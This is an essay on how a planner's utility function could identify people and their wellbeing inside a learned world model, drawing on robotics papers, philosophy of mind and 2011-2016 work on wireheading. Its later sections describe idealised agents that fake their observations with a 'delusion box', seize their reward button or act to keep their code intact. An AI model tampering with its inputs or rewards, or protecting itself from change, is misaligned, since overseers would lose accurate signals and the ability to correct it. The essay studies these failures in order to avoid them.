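# Finding People and Their Wellbeing Inside a Learned Simulation of the World

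## How a utility function reads a simulator

Some artificial intelligence systems choose what to do by simulating the results of their options. They use a *world model*, a learned program that predicts what will happen, given past observations and a course of action. A *utility function* gives each possible outcome a number, and a planner searches for the course of action whose predicted outcome has the highest number.

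Suppose the designers want that number to depend on people: who is alive in the predicted outcome, and how well their lives go. The utility function then has to get those facts out of the model's description. A description in plain English might contain them already. A description in terms of particles has no entry for people at all. Rohin Shah, summarising work by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano in the Alignment Newsletter, asked of a detailed physics simulation: "how do you find the 'humans' and evaluate how 'happy' they are?" (Shah added that an answer needs at least "universality", roughly an overseer who knows everything the model knows.)

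A model's *ontology* is the set of basic things and properties in which it describes the world. *Ontology identification* means finding which parts of that ontology correspond to human concepts, such as "person" or "faring well".

### Planning with a world model

V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta, runs the whole planning loop on a real robot arm. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) first trained an encoder, a network that turns an image into an array of numbers, on more than a million hours of video. They then used under 62 hours of robot footage to train a predictor, which forecasts the next array from the current one and a movement of the arm. They set the arm a task by giving it a picture of the finished job.

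The planner draws a batch of candidate action sequences at random. The predictor forecasts the array that each sequence would end with. Each candidate's score is the sum of the absolute differences between the numbers in that array and those in the array for the goal picture, and lower is better. The planner keeps the best candidates, draws a new batch around them, and repeats this several times. Then the arm makes only the first movement of the winning plan, the camera takes a new picture, and planning starts again. In reaching tests in laboratories that did not appear in the training footage, the arm came within 4 centimetres of its target.

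Utility here is the negative of the distance to the goal, with no reference to a gripper or a cup. This works because someone could photograph the goal. But no photograph can show that a population's lives are going well, since people smiling in a picture may have lives that are going badly in many ways.

### What the score can apply to

One option is to score the predicted observations. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent that learns to act in any computable environment, originally maximised a reward signal that arrived with its observations. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) replaced the reward with a utility function over the whole history of actions and observations. Such a function can rank any two histories, but people affect the ranking only through the traces they leave in them. If someone walks out of the camera's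 view, a function that scores each frame separately treats her as gone. A function of the whole history could place her in the next room, but only if its designers built in that inference, which amounts to putting a second world model inside the utility function. Scoring observations also gives the planner a reason to tamper with its sensors.

Designers can instead have the model predict in human terms. Berg, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic World Models*, trained a model that draws no picture of the future. It takes the current image, a proposed sequence of actions and a plain question, such as whether the gripper is touching the block, and outputs the probability of an answer. A task is then a list of questions Qᵢ, each with a wanted answer Aᵢ and a weight Wᵢ. For a current image S and a sequence of actions a,

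value of a plan = Σᵢ Wᵢ · p(Aᵢ | S, a, Qᵢ)

Planning with this score raised the starting policies' average success from 14.4% to 81.6% on one set of simulated robot tasks and from 45.3% to 76.0% on another. *Planning with Reasoning using Vision Language World Model* (2025), from Meta, describes a model that forecasts actions and changes in the world as text. A second trained model then scores how far the forecast is from the goal in meaning.

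Berg and colleagues generated their training answers from the simulator's own record of where each block was on the table. They also tried getting answers from off-the-shelf vision-language models, which were 87 to 92% accurate when checked against that record. No comparable record exists of how people fare, so answers about wellbeing would have to come from what people report and how they behave.

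The remaining option is to score the model's learned internal state directly, as V-JEPA 2 does. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) does this with a small trained network, called the reward head, that predicts reward from the model's internal representation. The paper's system, Dreamer 4, learned to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft, a task of over 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, entirely from recorded play. Dreamer 4 practises inside its world model instead of searching at every step, but the score guides the choice of actions in both designs.

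People are especially hard to find in a simulator's internal states. A V-JEPA 2 state is an array of 16 × 16 × 1,408 numbers, about 360,000 in total, and none of them is labeled.

### The extraction function

Write s for a state of the world model. A utility function that cares about people then has the form

U(s) = V(h(s))

Here h is the *extraction function*, which takes the state and returns the facts the utility function depends on. V assigns a value to those facts. If h returns "Ana is alive and faring well, Ben is alive and faring badly", then V determines how much better the outcome would be if Ben were faring well too. In chess h is trivial, because the program's state lists the pieces by name and the rules define checkmate in terms of those pieces. Nobody has written rules that define a person in terms of the numbers in a V-JEPA 2 state.

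For people, h must both identify each person and estimate how well they are faring. Identifying people includes distinguishing them from statues, corpses and films of people. The function can do either task well and still fail at the other. It might identify every living person but classify a grimace as a smile, or it might estimate moods accurately but miss everyone who is asleep.

The formula alone constrains little. Dreamer 4's reward head fits it if h returns the state unchanged and V does all the computation. The split is useful when h returns facts that a person could check.

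### Two functions that agree until they don't

In a simple example, a world model represents a house as a four-by-four grid and stores three numbers, a, b and c, for each cell. The designers have a large set of recorded states, with notes on who was where and how they were doing. Two people live in the house, and in every recorded state a and b are both 1 in the two cells where they stand and 0 everywhere else. The number c is the cell's temperature, which has always been between 5 and 20 degrees. The warmer the residents were, the better they fared.

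The designers do not know that a registers a human outline and b registers breathing. They write two candidates for h. The outline function counts a person wherever a = 1 and returns the temperature there as that person's score. The breath function does the same wherever b = 1. V adds up the scores. The two candidates agree on every recorded state, so no test on the recordings can tell them apart.

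Both residents are at 5 degrees, and the planner is comparing two plans. It can bring firewood, which takes each resident to 18 degrees, or it can fetch four shop mannequins from the cellar and stand them around the stove, where they reach 20 degrees each while the residents stay at 5. The world model predicts both outcomes perfectly. Under the breath function, the firewood plan scores 18 + 18 = 36 and the mannequin plan scores 5 + 5 = 10, so the planner brings firewood. Under the outline function, the firewood plan still scores 36, but the mannequin plan scores 5 + 5 + (4 × 20) = 90, so the planner fetches the mannequins.

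Judging how people fare can go wrong in the same way. Suppose both candidates find people by their breathing, but the first returns the temperature c, as before, while the second returns c up to 20 degrees and 40 − c above that. The recordings stop at 20 degrees, so the candidates again agree on all of them. If a new plan would heat the residents' room to 60 degrees, the first candidate scores it at 120, far above the firewood plan, and the second scores it at −40.

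*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies a similar example, in which a simulated mouse searches a maze for cheese. The cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" call for the same behaviour in most training mazes. The paper proves that if the share of training mazes that distinguish the two goals is no larger than the shortfall that training tolerates, then some policy passes training and still heads for the corner once the cheese moves. The paper is about which goal a trained policy ends up pursuing, while the grid example is about how a state is read, but both have the same gap in the data.

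As a remedy, they propose letting an adversary pick the mazes in which the mouse falls furthest short of the best possible result. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary moves the cheese out of the corner. This worked better than ordinary training in their experiments, though not every time. It depends on a reliable reward signal in those mazes. In the house, someone would need to know already that mannequins don't count, and be able to give the right answer for every other strange state the adversary found.

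### Why a better simulator is not enough

One might hope that the problem fades as world models improve. In the house the model was already perfect. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, give the general version, a limit on how far a policy's total reward in the learned model can differ from its total reward in the real environment:

gap ≤ R / (1 − γ) + K · D

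R is the largest error in scoring a single step, and D is the largest error in predicting one. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less, and K depends on γ and on how sharply the dynamics, the rewards and the policy respond to small changes. Perfect prediction would make D zero but leave the first term unchanged. With γ = 0.99, that term allows a gap of a hundred times the per-step scoring error. The limit is loose, and in the paper's tests the typical gap was about 1/29 of it on one benchmark and 1/286 on another.

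In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) let their planner use the true simulator, so that any failure came from the scorer, which they trained on preferences between pairs of clips. For a drawer-opening task, one of them labelled 300 pairs blind and agreed with the true ranking on 97.6% of the pairs that got a definite answer. The drawer opened in all 20 runs with a gentle search but in none of the 20 with a hard search. Across their tasks, harder search cut the true return by up to 76%, while the scorers' accuracy on held-out labels stayed between 75% and 97%. Training on 2,000 synthetic labels made hard search safe on the drawer task, but on a plate-sliding task hard search still cut the return from 977 to 319.

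Their explanation is that the important measure is the spread of the scorer's error across the plans that the planner itself proposes, not accuracy on held-out examples. They prove that picking the best-scoring of 256 plans can, in the worst case, overstate the gain by about 16 times that spread. An h trained on examples of people faring well and badly would also be a learned scorer, and a planner would search against it in the same way.

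The fault can also lie in a score that ignores what the state contains. In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, Singh (2026) found that a simple linear probe could recover positions almost exactly (R² of 0.99) from the internal state of a world model of a simulated two-room space. But the planner's score, the squared distance between the predicted state and the goal state, stopped rising at about 80 units of real distance and fell beyond about 120, so moving away from a distant goal could count as progress. When Singh replaced the score with a learned estimate of how many steps apart two states are, and left the world model unchanged, success on distant goals rose from 26% to 98%.

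That result comes from one toy environment, and the repair worked poorly on another set of weights whose predictions were less accurate. There, the learned estimate reached 34%, while a plain linear reading of position reached 70%. Singh attributes this to the predicted states drifting away from the states of real images, which hurt the learned estimate more than the linear reading.

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, found a starker case on a set of robot-arm tasks. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, their planner's score separated successes from failures at 0.94 when applied to real outcomes, but at only 0.54 when applied to the model's predictions of those outcomes. An extraction function that works on every real scene it is tested on could therefore still fail inside a planner, which gives it only predictions. In two of their four environments, though,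 the search was usually at fault, because it had never tried a known solution that would have scored better.

### Three accounts of faring well

Even if h could read states perfectly, we would still have to specify what it should look for. Wellbeing is how well a life goes for the person living it, and philosophers disagree about what that consists in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* follows the standard division into three kinds of theory. Hedonists hold that wellbeing is the balance of pleasure over pain, so h would have to find pleasant and painful experiences and measure their strength and duration. Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want, so h would have to read the desire in the person's head and then check the rest of the world to see whether it has been satisfied, which can happen without the person ever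 finding out. Objective list theories name certain goods, such as knowledge and friendship, that benefit people over and above any pleasure or satisfied desire. To apply these theories, h would need a way to recognise each good on the list, including friendship, which is spread over two people and many years.

The three would often give similar scores to ordinary lives, since people tend to want friends and enjoy having them, but their scores differ in unfamiliar cases. Robert Nozick imagined an experience machine that gives its user, for life, the convincing experience of (say) writing a great novel. A hedonist's h scores this life very highly, and a planner using that h might well rank plugging everyone in above every other plan. A desire theorist's h counts the user's desire to write a novel as unfulfilled, because no novel exists, and an h based on real achievements has none to count.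 John Rawls imagined a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. If she gets to do it, a desire theorist's h scores her life highly, but an h that counts knowledge and friendship gives it a very low score.

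## Philosophers on whether the physical facts settle who is happy

Even if a simulator gets every particle right and everyone agrees on a theory of wellbeing, the particles might not determine whether Alice is happy. If they do, it might still be impossible for anyone to work out the answer from them. Philosophers of mind argued over both points in the 1980s and 1990s, often using water as a test case.

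Physicalism is the thesis that everything is physical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* (2001) explains it with David Lewis's example of a picture printed in dots. The picture may be symmetrical or cluttered, but it consists only of dots and gaps, so two such pictures can't differ in symmetry unless they differ in a dot somewhere. Likewise, if physicalism is true, no possible world physically identical to ours differs from it in who is happy.

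Someone could accept that the physical facts settle who is happy and still doubt that anyone could infer the happiness from the physics. In *The Physicalist's Tight Squeeze*, Howell (2015) says physicalists agree that the physical truths entail all the others, but disagree about whether one can know this *a priori*, with a justification that doesn't rest on experience.

### From particles to water

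In *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation*, Chalmers and Jackson (2001) argue that ordinary truths about nature, such as that water covers much of the planet, can be deduced a priori from more basic truths. They start from P, the conjunction of all the truths of a completed physics, including its laws, and add three things because P alone is not enough.

T is a "that's all" clause, stating that the world contains nothing beyond what the other premises require. Without it, P is compatible with there being angels as well as particles. I is a "you are here" marker. It is needed because the universe might hold two planets with liquids that look the same, H2O on one and another compound, XYZ, on the other, and a reader can't tell from P which planet she is on. Q is the complete truth about what it is like to be each conscious subject at each moment, included because concepts such as "red"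 and "hot" depend on how things look and feel.

Their thesis is that for any ordinary truth M about the natural world, an ideal reasoner could know a priori that

PQTI → M

The argument has two steps. First, the reasoner works out the shape, composition and movement of every larger body from the positions, velocities and masses of the particles, which involves only a change of scale. Second, the reasoner uses Q, which adds how each body would look and feel to someone nearby. A reasoner who has the concept of water then knows which bodies are water, because nothing relevant is left to find out. Chalmers and Jackson imagine a person with a "virtual world" machine. Its supercomputer stores P and does the scaling up, and its virtual reality device supplies the experiences in Q. She can zoom in on any region to see whether it contains water. The machine gives her no information beyond PQTI.

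She doesn't need a definition of water. Chalmers and Jackson illustrate this with a well-known case from Edmund Gettier. Smith has good reason to believe that Jones owns a Ford, and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones doesn't own a Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Readers judge that Smith's belief is true and justified but isn't knowledge. They can judge this from a description that never mentions knowledge, even though four decades of attempts haven't produced a definition of knowledge that most philosophers accept.

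The lack of a definition of "person" doesn't show that a reader couldn't find the people in the physics. But it makes it unlikely that anyone will write the extraction function as a short formula. Chalmers and Jackson themselves expect any inference from one vocabulary to a distant one to need a long and unwieldy premise.

They also accept that many concepts are vague in ways that no amount of physical information can resolve. When doctors found several diseases behind what they had called rheumatism, the word came to refer to the syndrome, but it could just as reasonably have come to refer to the most common of the diseases. If "happy" has cases like that, people will have to decide whether the word applies.

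The thesis covers who is alive, since "life" is one of the paper's main examples, but not how they are doing, because Chalmers and Jackson restrict M to truths outside the psychological, social and evaluative domains. They believe that PQTI also implies truths about beliefs and desires, but they don't argue for this in the paper. Alice's feelings are already in Q.

### Concepts alone, or concepts and theories

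Block and Stalnaker (1999), in *Conceptual Analysis, Dualism, and the Explanatory Gap*, deny that even truths about water follow a priori from the physical facts. They imagine a woman who has never heard of molecules and is given a complete theory of physics and a microphysical description of boiling water. She can't deduce that water is boiling, because for all she knows she lives on a planet where the watery stuff is XYZ rather than H₂O. Chalmers and Jackson reply that she lacks the indexical information, which they call I, that would tell her where she is.

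Another objection concerns "ghost heat", a nonphysical substance that exists alongside molecular motion and does everything it does. If ghost heat existed, the physics would be the same but there would be two kinds of heat, so "heat is molecular motion" would be false. According to the objection, we reject ghost heat because a world without it is simpler, not by deducing its absence from the physics. The reply is that T rules out ghost heat. We use simplicity to help establish that PQTI is true, but we don't need it to infer M from PQTI.

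Block and Stalnaker's best objection is that when people judge what would count as water in an imagined case, they draw on theories and rules of method absorbed from science as well as on their concepts. If so, the judgment rests on experience after all. In reply, Chalmers and Jackson take one such background belief, such as the belief that the world is simple, and imagine a person considering a complete description of a world that isn't. If the belief still guides her in saying where the water is, it can't be what justifies her judgment, since it is false of that world. If it guides her only when she considers simple worlds, she can tell from the description that the world is simple. So the belief may have shaped her concept or may serve as a step in her reasoning, but she doesn't have to assume it beforehand as a premise.

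Polger, in *H2O, 'Water', and Transparent Reduction*, thinks this misses part of the objection. Readers of Gettier's story may be applying a tacit theory of knowledge rather than just unpacking their concept of it, and chemists may do the same with water. Both sides grant that people judge such cases correctly, so their correct judgments can't show whether they are applying a theory or just unpacking a concept. A later paper, *Blocking the A Priori Passage*, argues that the reasoner must already hold rules linking the microphysical level to the macroscopic one, and that Chalmers and Jackson can't account for those rules without making their position trivial.

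Schaffer (2017), in *The Ground Between the Gaps*, challenges the supposedly easy step, arguing that even getting from two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom to a molecule requires a principle about when parts make up a whole. Chalmers and Jackson had anticipated a milder worry, whether it is a priori that a body's mass is the sum of the masses of its parts, and were willing to include such principles in P. That works for mass, but a principle of composition looks more like metaphysics than physics.

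Anyone who wants to read a simulator can easily supply I-style premises and principles of composition. Both camps think that a well-informed reader could find the water. They disagree about whether she would need theories as well as concepts, but human designers have both.

### Happiness as a feeling

The case is harder if Alice's happiness consists, at least partly, in what it is like to be her. Facts about what it is like to be someone belong to Q, which Chalmers and Jackson included among their premises. Two arguments suggest that nobody could derive Q from the other premises.

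Frank Jackson's knowledge argument (1982) imagines a woman named Mary who has spent her life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned every physical fact about colour vision. When she leaves and sees something red, she seems to learn what seeing red is like. If she does, there was a fact she couldn't deduce from the physical ones. A version for happiness would imagine someone who knows the position of every atom in a joyful brain but has never felt joy.

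The other argument uses zombies, which in this debate are physical duplicates of people but have no experience. Its premises are that we can coherently conceive of a world physically identical to ours but without experience, and that whatever we can coherently conceive is possible. If both are true, the physical facts don't determine the experiences. Alice's zombie twin sleeps well, laughs with her friends and tells them how happy she is. An extraction function that read only the physical facts would give Alice and her twin the same score.

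Chalmers explains in *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism* that both arguments are inferences from a gap in what we can know to a gap in the world. Goff reports in *Grounding, Essence, and the Knowledge Argument* that few philosophers now dispute the gap in knowledge, but that the inference is much more contentious.

Daniel Dennett is one of the few. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, *Phenomenal Concepts and Phenomenal Knowledge*, Dennett holds that Mary would learn nothing on leaving the room, and that we think otherwise because we can't properly imagine having all the physical knowledge. Chalmers calls this kind of view *type-A materialism*. It holds that truths about experience follow a priori from physical truths, perhaps because concepts such as "pain" pick out whatever plays a certain role in a person's mental life.

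Jackson, who argued against physicalism in 1982, now holds in *Physicalism and the A Priori* that the knowledge and zombie arguments both contain an error, though he admits that they remain intuitively appealing. He also argues against accepting physicalism while denying that the mental facts can be deduced from the physical ones, because having a concept means knowing what it takes for something to fall under it. For example, a student who has no idea what would make something a carbon sink hasn't learned the concept of a carbon sink. So if pain is a physical property, people who have the concept of pain can't be wholly ignorant of which property it is.

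A middle position, *type-B materialism*, holds that experience is physical even though we can't deduce what it is like from the physical facts. In *On Leaving Out What It's Like*, Levine (1993) argues that physical theories don't explain why a brain state feels the way it does, but that nobody has shown that anything about the feeling is nonphysical. In *Conceivability, Possibility and the Mind-Body Problem*, Balog (1999) attributes this gap in explanation to our concepts of experience. She argues that a zombie could use the same reasoning that is used against materialism, start from true premises, and falsely conclude that it had nonphysical properties. Chalmers and Jackson reply that one of the premises, "I am conscious", would not be true if a zombie said it.

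Chalmers (2006), in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, poses a dilemma for anyone who explains the gap between physical facts and experience by saying that we have special concepts of experience. If we can conceive of physical duplicates of ourselves who lack those concepts, then physics hasn't explained the concepts. If we can't, then zombies, our physical duplicates without experience, have the concepts too, and the concepts don't explain how our situation differs from theirs. Type-B materialists can reject the second half by denying that our situation differs from a zombie's in the way Chalmers supposes, so the dilemma isn't decisive.

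For reading a simulator, though, the choice between type-B materialism and dualism makes little difference. A type-B materialist needs identities such as "this feeling is that brain state", and Chalmers and Jackson point out that these play the same explanatory role as the laws a dualist posits between brain and mind. In both cases people infer the rule from observed correlations and can't derive it from physics. Later sections call such a rule a *bridging hypothesis*, meaning a proposed rule that links low-level facts to high-level ones. A planner doesn't need to worry about zombies either, since a dualist who believes in such laws thinks that they hold in our world, where Alice's brain and her happiness go together. The problem is that the rule would come from the brains of people who could say how they felt, and a planner might consider futures full of brains that are nothing like theirs.

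### A rock that runs every program

A type-A materialist may hope to avoid bridging hypotheses by identifying happiness with a kind of computation. The extraction function would then have to detect that computation in the physics. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system implements every *finite automaton*, which is a list of states with a rule for which state follows which. If he is right, the function would find the computation everywhere.

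Putnam's example has two states, A and B, each of which leads to the other. Between 12:00 and 12:07, a rock passes through a series of exact physical conditions. The set s₁ contains the conditions from the first minute, s₂ those from the second, and so on up to s₇. The rock never returns to exactly the same condition, because the light and gravity reaching it keep changing, so the seven sets don't overlap. If A corresponds to "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇" and B to "s₂ or s₄ or s₆", the rock goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A, as the rule requires.

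Say that A is contentment and B is distress. A different automaton, in which each state leads only to itself, fits the same rock just as well:

| Minute starting at | 12:00 | 12:01 | 12:02 | 12:03 | 12:04 | 12:05 | 12:06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition of the rock | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ | s₅ | s₆ | s₇ |
| Alternating automaton | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |
| Constant automaton, started in A | A | A | A | A | A | A | A |
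| Constant automaton, started in B | B | B | B | B | B | B | B |

So the rock has mood swings, or is content throughout, or is miserable throughout, depending on how someone groups the sets.

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replies that an implementation has to do more than match one run. A videotape of someone's life also goes through the right sequence, but it isn't a mind. In an implementation, if the system were in A, it would have to go to B, no matter how it got into A. The rock fails this test, since a slightly different draught at 12:01 would have put it in a condition outside s₂. The requirement also covers states that never come up. When the constant automaton starts in A, every set counts as A, so nothing in the rock corresponds to B.

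Chalmers then shows that this reply isn't enough. He considers a rock with a clock, a part that steps reliably through a series of states, and a dial, a part that stays wherever someone sets it. For the constant automaton, every clock state can count as A when the dial is at 1 and as B when the dial is at 2. The rock would then behave correctly from either state. The same method works for every automaton that takes no input.

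Adding inputs helps less than one would expect, because a system with a dial and a record of its inputs implements every automaton with the same outward behaviour. With these parts, a device that prints 0 whatever number it receives would implement a program that tests whether the number is prime and prints 0 either way.

Dividing each state into parts does work. In a *combinatorial-state automaton*, a state is a list of components, such as the neurons of a brain, and a rule sets each component's next value based on the others. Chalmers requires that each component have its own region of the physical system, and that the system behave correctly for every combination of values. A system could fake this only if every component stored the history of all the others. With three components, such a system would triple in size at every step, and after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its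 original size.

That rules out the rock but not impossibly large fakes, which Chalmers leaves as an open problem. He also suspects that the rule about separate regions is too strict, since computers with virtual memory move their data around. This strictness matters for learned simulators, because they need not store each part of Alice's brain in its own set of numbers.

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, objects to the appeal to what a system would have done in other circumstances. Bishop relies on a weaker result than Putnam's, that over a finite time every open system goes through the same sequence of states as a given program run. If the sequence were enough for experience, every open system would have whatever experience the program run produces. Chalmers himself mentions a puzzle from Tim Maudlin that supports the same objection. Blocking a connection in a part of the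 brain that is inactive at the time changes what the brain would have done, but it is hard to believe that it changes what the person feels.

Shagrir argues that on the available theories, including Chalmers's, one physical system could implement several complex automata at once, and so might have several minds. Chalmers accepts something like this for a computer that runs two sufficiently complex AI programs. If one body had several minds, a function that counts people by counting bodies would give the wrong total.

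If Chalmers is right, recordings of a simulated system can't establish that it implements a given computation. Someone would have to change parts of the simulated state, run the simulation forward and check whether the system responds as that computation requires. This requirement is also relevant to the formal tests for agents that researchers have proposed since 2015.

### Granting the facts and still asking

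G. E. Moore argued in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that nobody can define "good" in descriptive terms. If someone proposes that "good" means "pleasant", we can still sensibly ask whether a pleasant thing is good, whereas we can't sensibly ask whether a bachelor is unmarried. Moore thought every proposed definition would leave this kind of question open.

Moore was writing about goodness in general, but one can ask the same question about wellbeing. A desire theorist and an objective list theorist could both know everything about Rawls's grass-counting mathematician, down to her neurons, including how she feels and that she is getting what she most wants. They would still disagree about whether her life is going well, even though neither knows a fact that the other doesn't.

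William Frankena objected in 1939 that Moore's argument assumes its conclusion. If "good" did mean "pleasant", the question would seem open only to people who hadn't yet seen the answer. Gettier's case gives this objection some force, because hardly anyone had noticed that justified true belief can fall short of knowledge, though one can work it out by thought alone. Later naturalists added that "this is H2O, but is it water?" was a sensible question before chemists answered it, although water was H2O all along. An open question may therefore reflect how we understand our words without showing that the properties are different.

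A reader might find that neither reply closes the question for wellbeing. More information settled what water is, but the two theorists already have all the information there is. Chalmers and Jackson leave room for this objection, since they name morality as a domain in which truths might not follow from PQTI. Writing alone, Jackson argued in *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998) that ethical properties are descriptive properties.

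Even on Moore's view, two lives that are exactly alike in every other respect can't differ in how good they are. The open question is therefore a problem only for inferring how Alice fares from a description of her. Designers could have h return descriptive facts, such as what she feels and whether she gets what she wants, and leave the evaluation to V. Somebody would still have to choose a theory of wellbeing, but the choice would be made in V, where people can inspect it.

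### Determined, deducible, represented

A state *determines* that Alice is happy if no possible state could match it exactly while she was unhappy. Physicalists believe that the complete physical state of the world determines whether she is happy. Dualists believe this only if the laws linking brains and feelings stay the same. Neither view implies that a learned model's state determines it, because that state leaves out most of the world. Alice might look the same on camera on a day when she is content and on a day when she is hiding her grief, and the 360,000 numbers of a V-JEPA 2 state might be the same on both days. The state would then leave her happiness undetermined even if philosophical zombies were impossible.

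The fact is *deducible* if an ideal reasoner could infer it from the state. Whether she could depends on which extra premises she may use. A type-A materialist allows her only her grasp of the concepts involved, a type-B materialist would add an identity between feelings and brain states, and a dualist would add a law linking the two. To conclude that Alice fares well, the reasoner may also need a theory of wellbeing. An ideal reasoner has unlimited memory and time, whereas a planner has to score thousands of futures before it acts.

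Whether the state *represents* the fact depends on how the state is organised. Jackson gives the example of a fuel gauge, which carries information about the petrol in the tank because its pointer moves with the amount. By that standard alone, any state that determined Alice's happiness would represent it, since her happiness couldn't change without a change somewhere in the state. A more useful standard requires an identifiable part of the state that varies with her happiness and that the model uses in its predictions.

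The dots in Lewis's picture determine that it is symmetrical, and anyone can deduce this by comparing the two halves, but a file that lists the dots has no entry for symmetry. A compressed file might instead store the left half and an instruction to mirror it, which would represent the symmetry. Learned models also compress, and an entry for Alice's mood can help a model predict what she will do next. That entry can be wrong. For example, the model might represent Alice as happy while the rest of its state represents her as crying.

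## Utility functions defined on a learned model, 2011 to 2016

An agent that scores only its own observations would use an entry about Alice's mood only to predict what it will observe next. In 2011 several researchers argued that a capable agent of this kind, such as AIXI in its original form, would take control of its reward signal instead of improving the world. One remedy was to define utility over the states of the learned model. Designers then had to identify diamonds, rooms or people in those states, and do so again whenever the model changed.

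### The motive to fake observations

In reinforcement learning, designers train an agent by sending it rewards. Dewey (2011) argued in *Learning What to Value* that such an agent's goal is to receive rewards, whatever the designers meant them to stand for. Suppose the designers press a button to send a reward every evening that Alice reports a good day. Once the agent can take over the button, pressing it all day brings more reward than looking after Alice.

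Dewey's alternative, the *value learner*, starts with many candidate utility functions and treats its experience as evidence about which one is right. It scores a possible history H of actions and observations as

score(H) = Σ_U P(U | H) · U(H)

so a candidate U counts for more when the evidence favours it. The designers have to specify what counts as evidence. The candidates still assign numbers to histories, though, and not to states of the world.

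Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), asked which kinds of agent would tamper with their own inputs. Their agents resemble AIXI and have unlimited computing power. They placed a *delusion box*, a device that can replace any observation with another, between the world and the agent's senses. The box at first lets every observation through unchanged, but each of the agent's actions includes a program for it.

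If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a reward maximiser does best by programming the box to report a reward of 1 forever. It may not be sure that the box exists. Let P be the probability it gives to that, and r̄ the average reward it would earn by ignoring a box that does exist. Using the box is worth at least P. Ignoring it is worth at most P·r̄ + (1 − P), even if a world without a box pays the full reward at every step. So the agent starts using the box, at the latest, when

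P > P·r̄ + (1 − P), which means P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

An agent that could earn 0.5 honestly switches by the time it is 67% sure of the box, and one that could earn 0.9 switches by 91%. Enough confidence in the box always makes an agent switch, unless honest work already earns the maximum.

Ring and Orseau gave similar arguments for two other agents. One has a goal that its observations can satisfy, such as seeing a certain picture, so it has the box produce the shortest sequence of observations that satisfies the goal. The other gets utility from predicting its next observation correctly, so it has the box produce observations that are easy to predict. Only an agent that seeks knowledge of its environment mostly leaves the box alone, because it learns nothing about the outside world from observations it has written itself.

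They then let the environment rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the only alternative to the original program is a "simpleton" that always receives a reward of 0. The original program, with the box, always receives 1. Its reward depends only on whether its code stays intact, so its best policy is the same as that of an agent whose only aim is to survive.

Ring and Orseau's arguments are about idealised agents and are informal, which they acknowledge by calling them "statements" and "arguments" instead of theorems and proofs. But the reasoning requires only that an agent's utility depends on its inputs and that the agent can alter them.

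### Scoring the inferred world

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, responded in 2012 with *model-based utility functions*, which compute utility in two steps. The agent first infers a model from its history H of actions and observations. It picks the program q with the highest value of P(H | q) · P(q), where P(q) favours short programs. It then scores a possible future history H′ by the states that q would have gone through:

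U(H′) = Σ_z P(z | H′, q) · u(z)

Here z is a sequence of internal states, and u does the work that V(h(s)) did in the first section.

In the earlier example of the house with the stove, the agent's utility might be the temperature of the residents' room. Lighting the stove brings the room to 18 degrees, and otherwise it stays at 5. The agent reads a thermometer through a delusion box, so it can light the stove and read 18, or leave the stove cold and have the box show 18. Both plans produce the same observations, so a utility function that took only observations would rank them equally, or rank the box higher if firewood cost anything.

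The agent can distinguish the two plans by using its record of past actions. On earlier days it tried the box, switched it off and read 5 again. In the simplest model that fits this history, the room was cold all along and the box changed only the reading. Under that model the stove plan scores 18 and the box plan scores 5. The agent no longer gains anything by using the box, so nobody has to forbid it. Hibbard (2015) maintains in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that utility functions of this kind avoid self-delusion.

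The argument holds only if the agent's model is accurate. Hibbard acknowledges this in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, but says that an agent with an inaccurate model has simpler problems. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while drying his hair.

Hibbard's proposal also requires the designers to attach u to the right part of the model. Any model that predicts the thermometer must represent the reading as well as the room. If the designers attach u to the reading by mistake, the box plan scores 18 and the motive to tamper returns. The proposal therefore removes the motive only if the extraction function already works.

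Designers cannot write u in its final form beforehand, because the model doesn't exist until the agent has learned it. They have to supply a description and match it to the structures in the learned model. Hibbard's book gives a reason to expect this to get harder. Engineers designed most of the world model in Google's self-driving car, so they could write a rule that the car waits for a bicycle coming up on its right. Hibbard contrasts this with an imaginary company whose AI talks to billions of customers and learns a model of human society from them. No one at the company could understand that model or write safeguards in its terms. Hibbard concludes that an AI should learn human values statistically, because people can't state them adequately as rules.

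Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, kept the reward signal but had the agent treat it as evidence about an unknown utility function, much as Dewey's value learner would. The agent may take an action only if, roughly, the rewards it expects to see match those it would expect from a signal that hadn't been tampered with. The designers don't have to list the forbidden forms of tampering, but they still have to specify what the utility function takes as input.

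### When the model changes

A utility function defined on a model's states works only with that model. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc gave the example of an agent that knows classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it calculates from the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts a quantum model that doesn't represent atoms, it can no longer calculate its utility. De Blanc called this an *ontological crisis* and proposed a way to translate the utility function from the old model to the new one.

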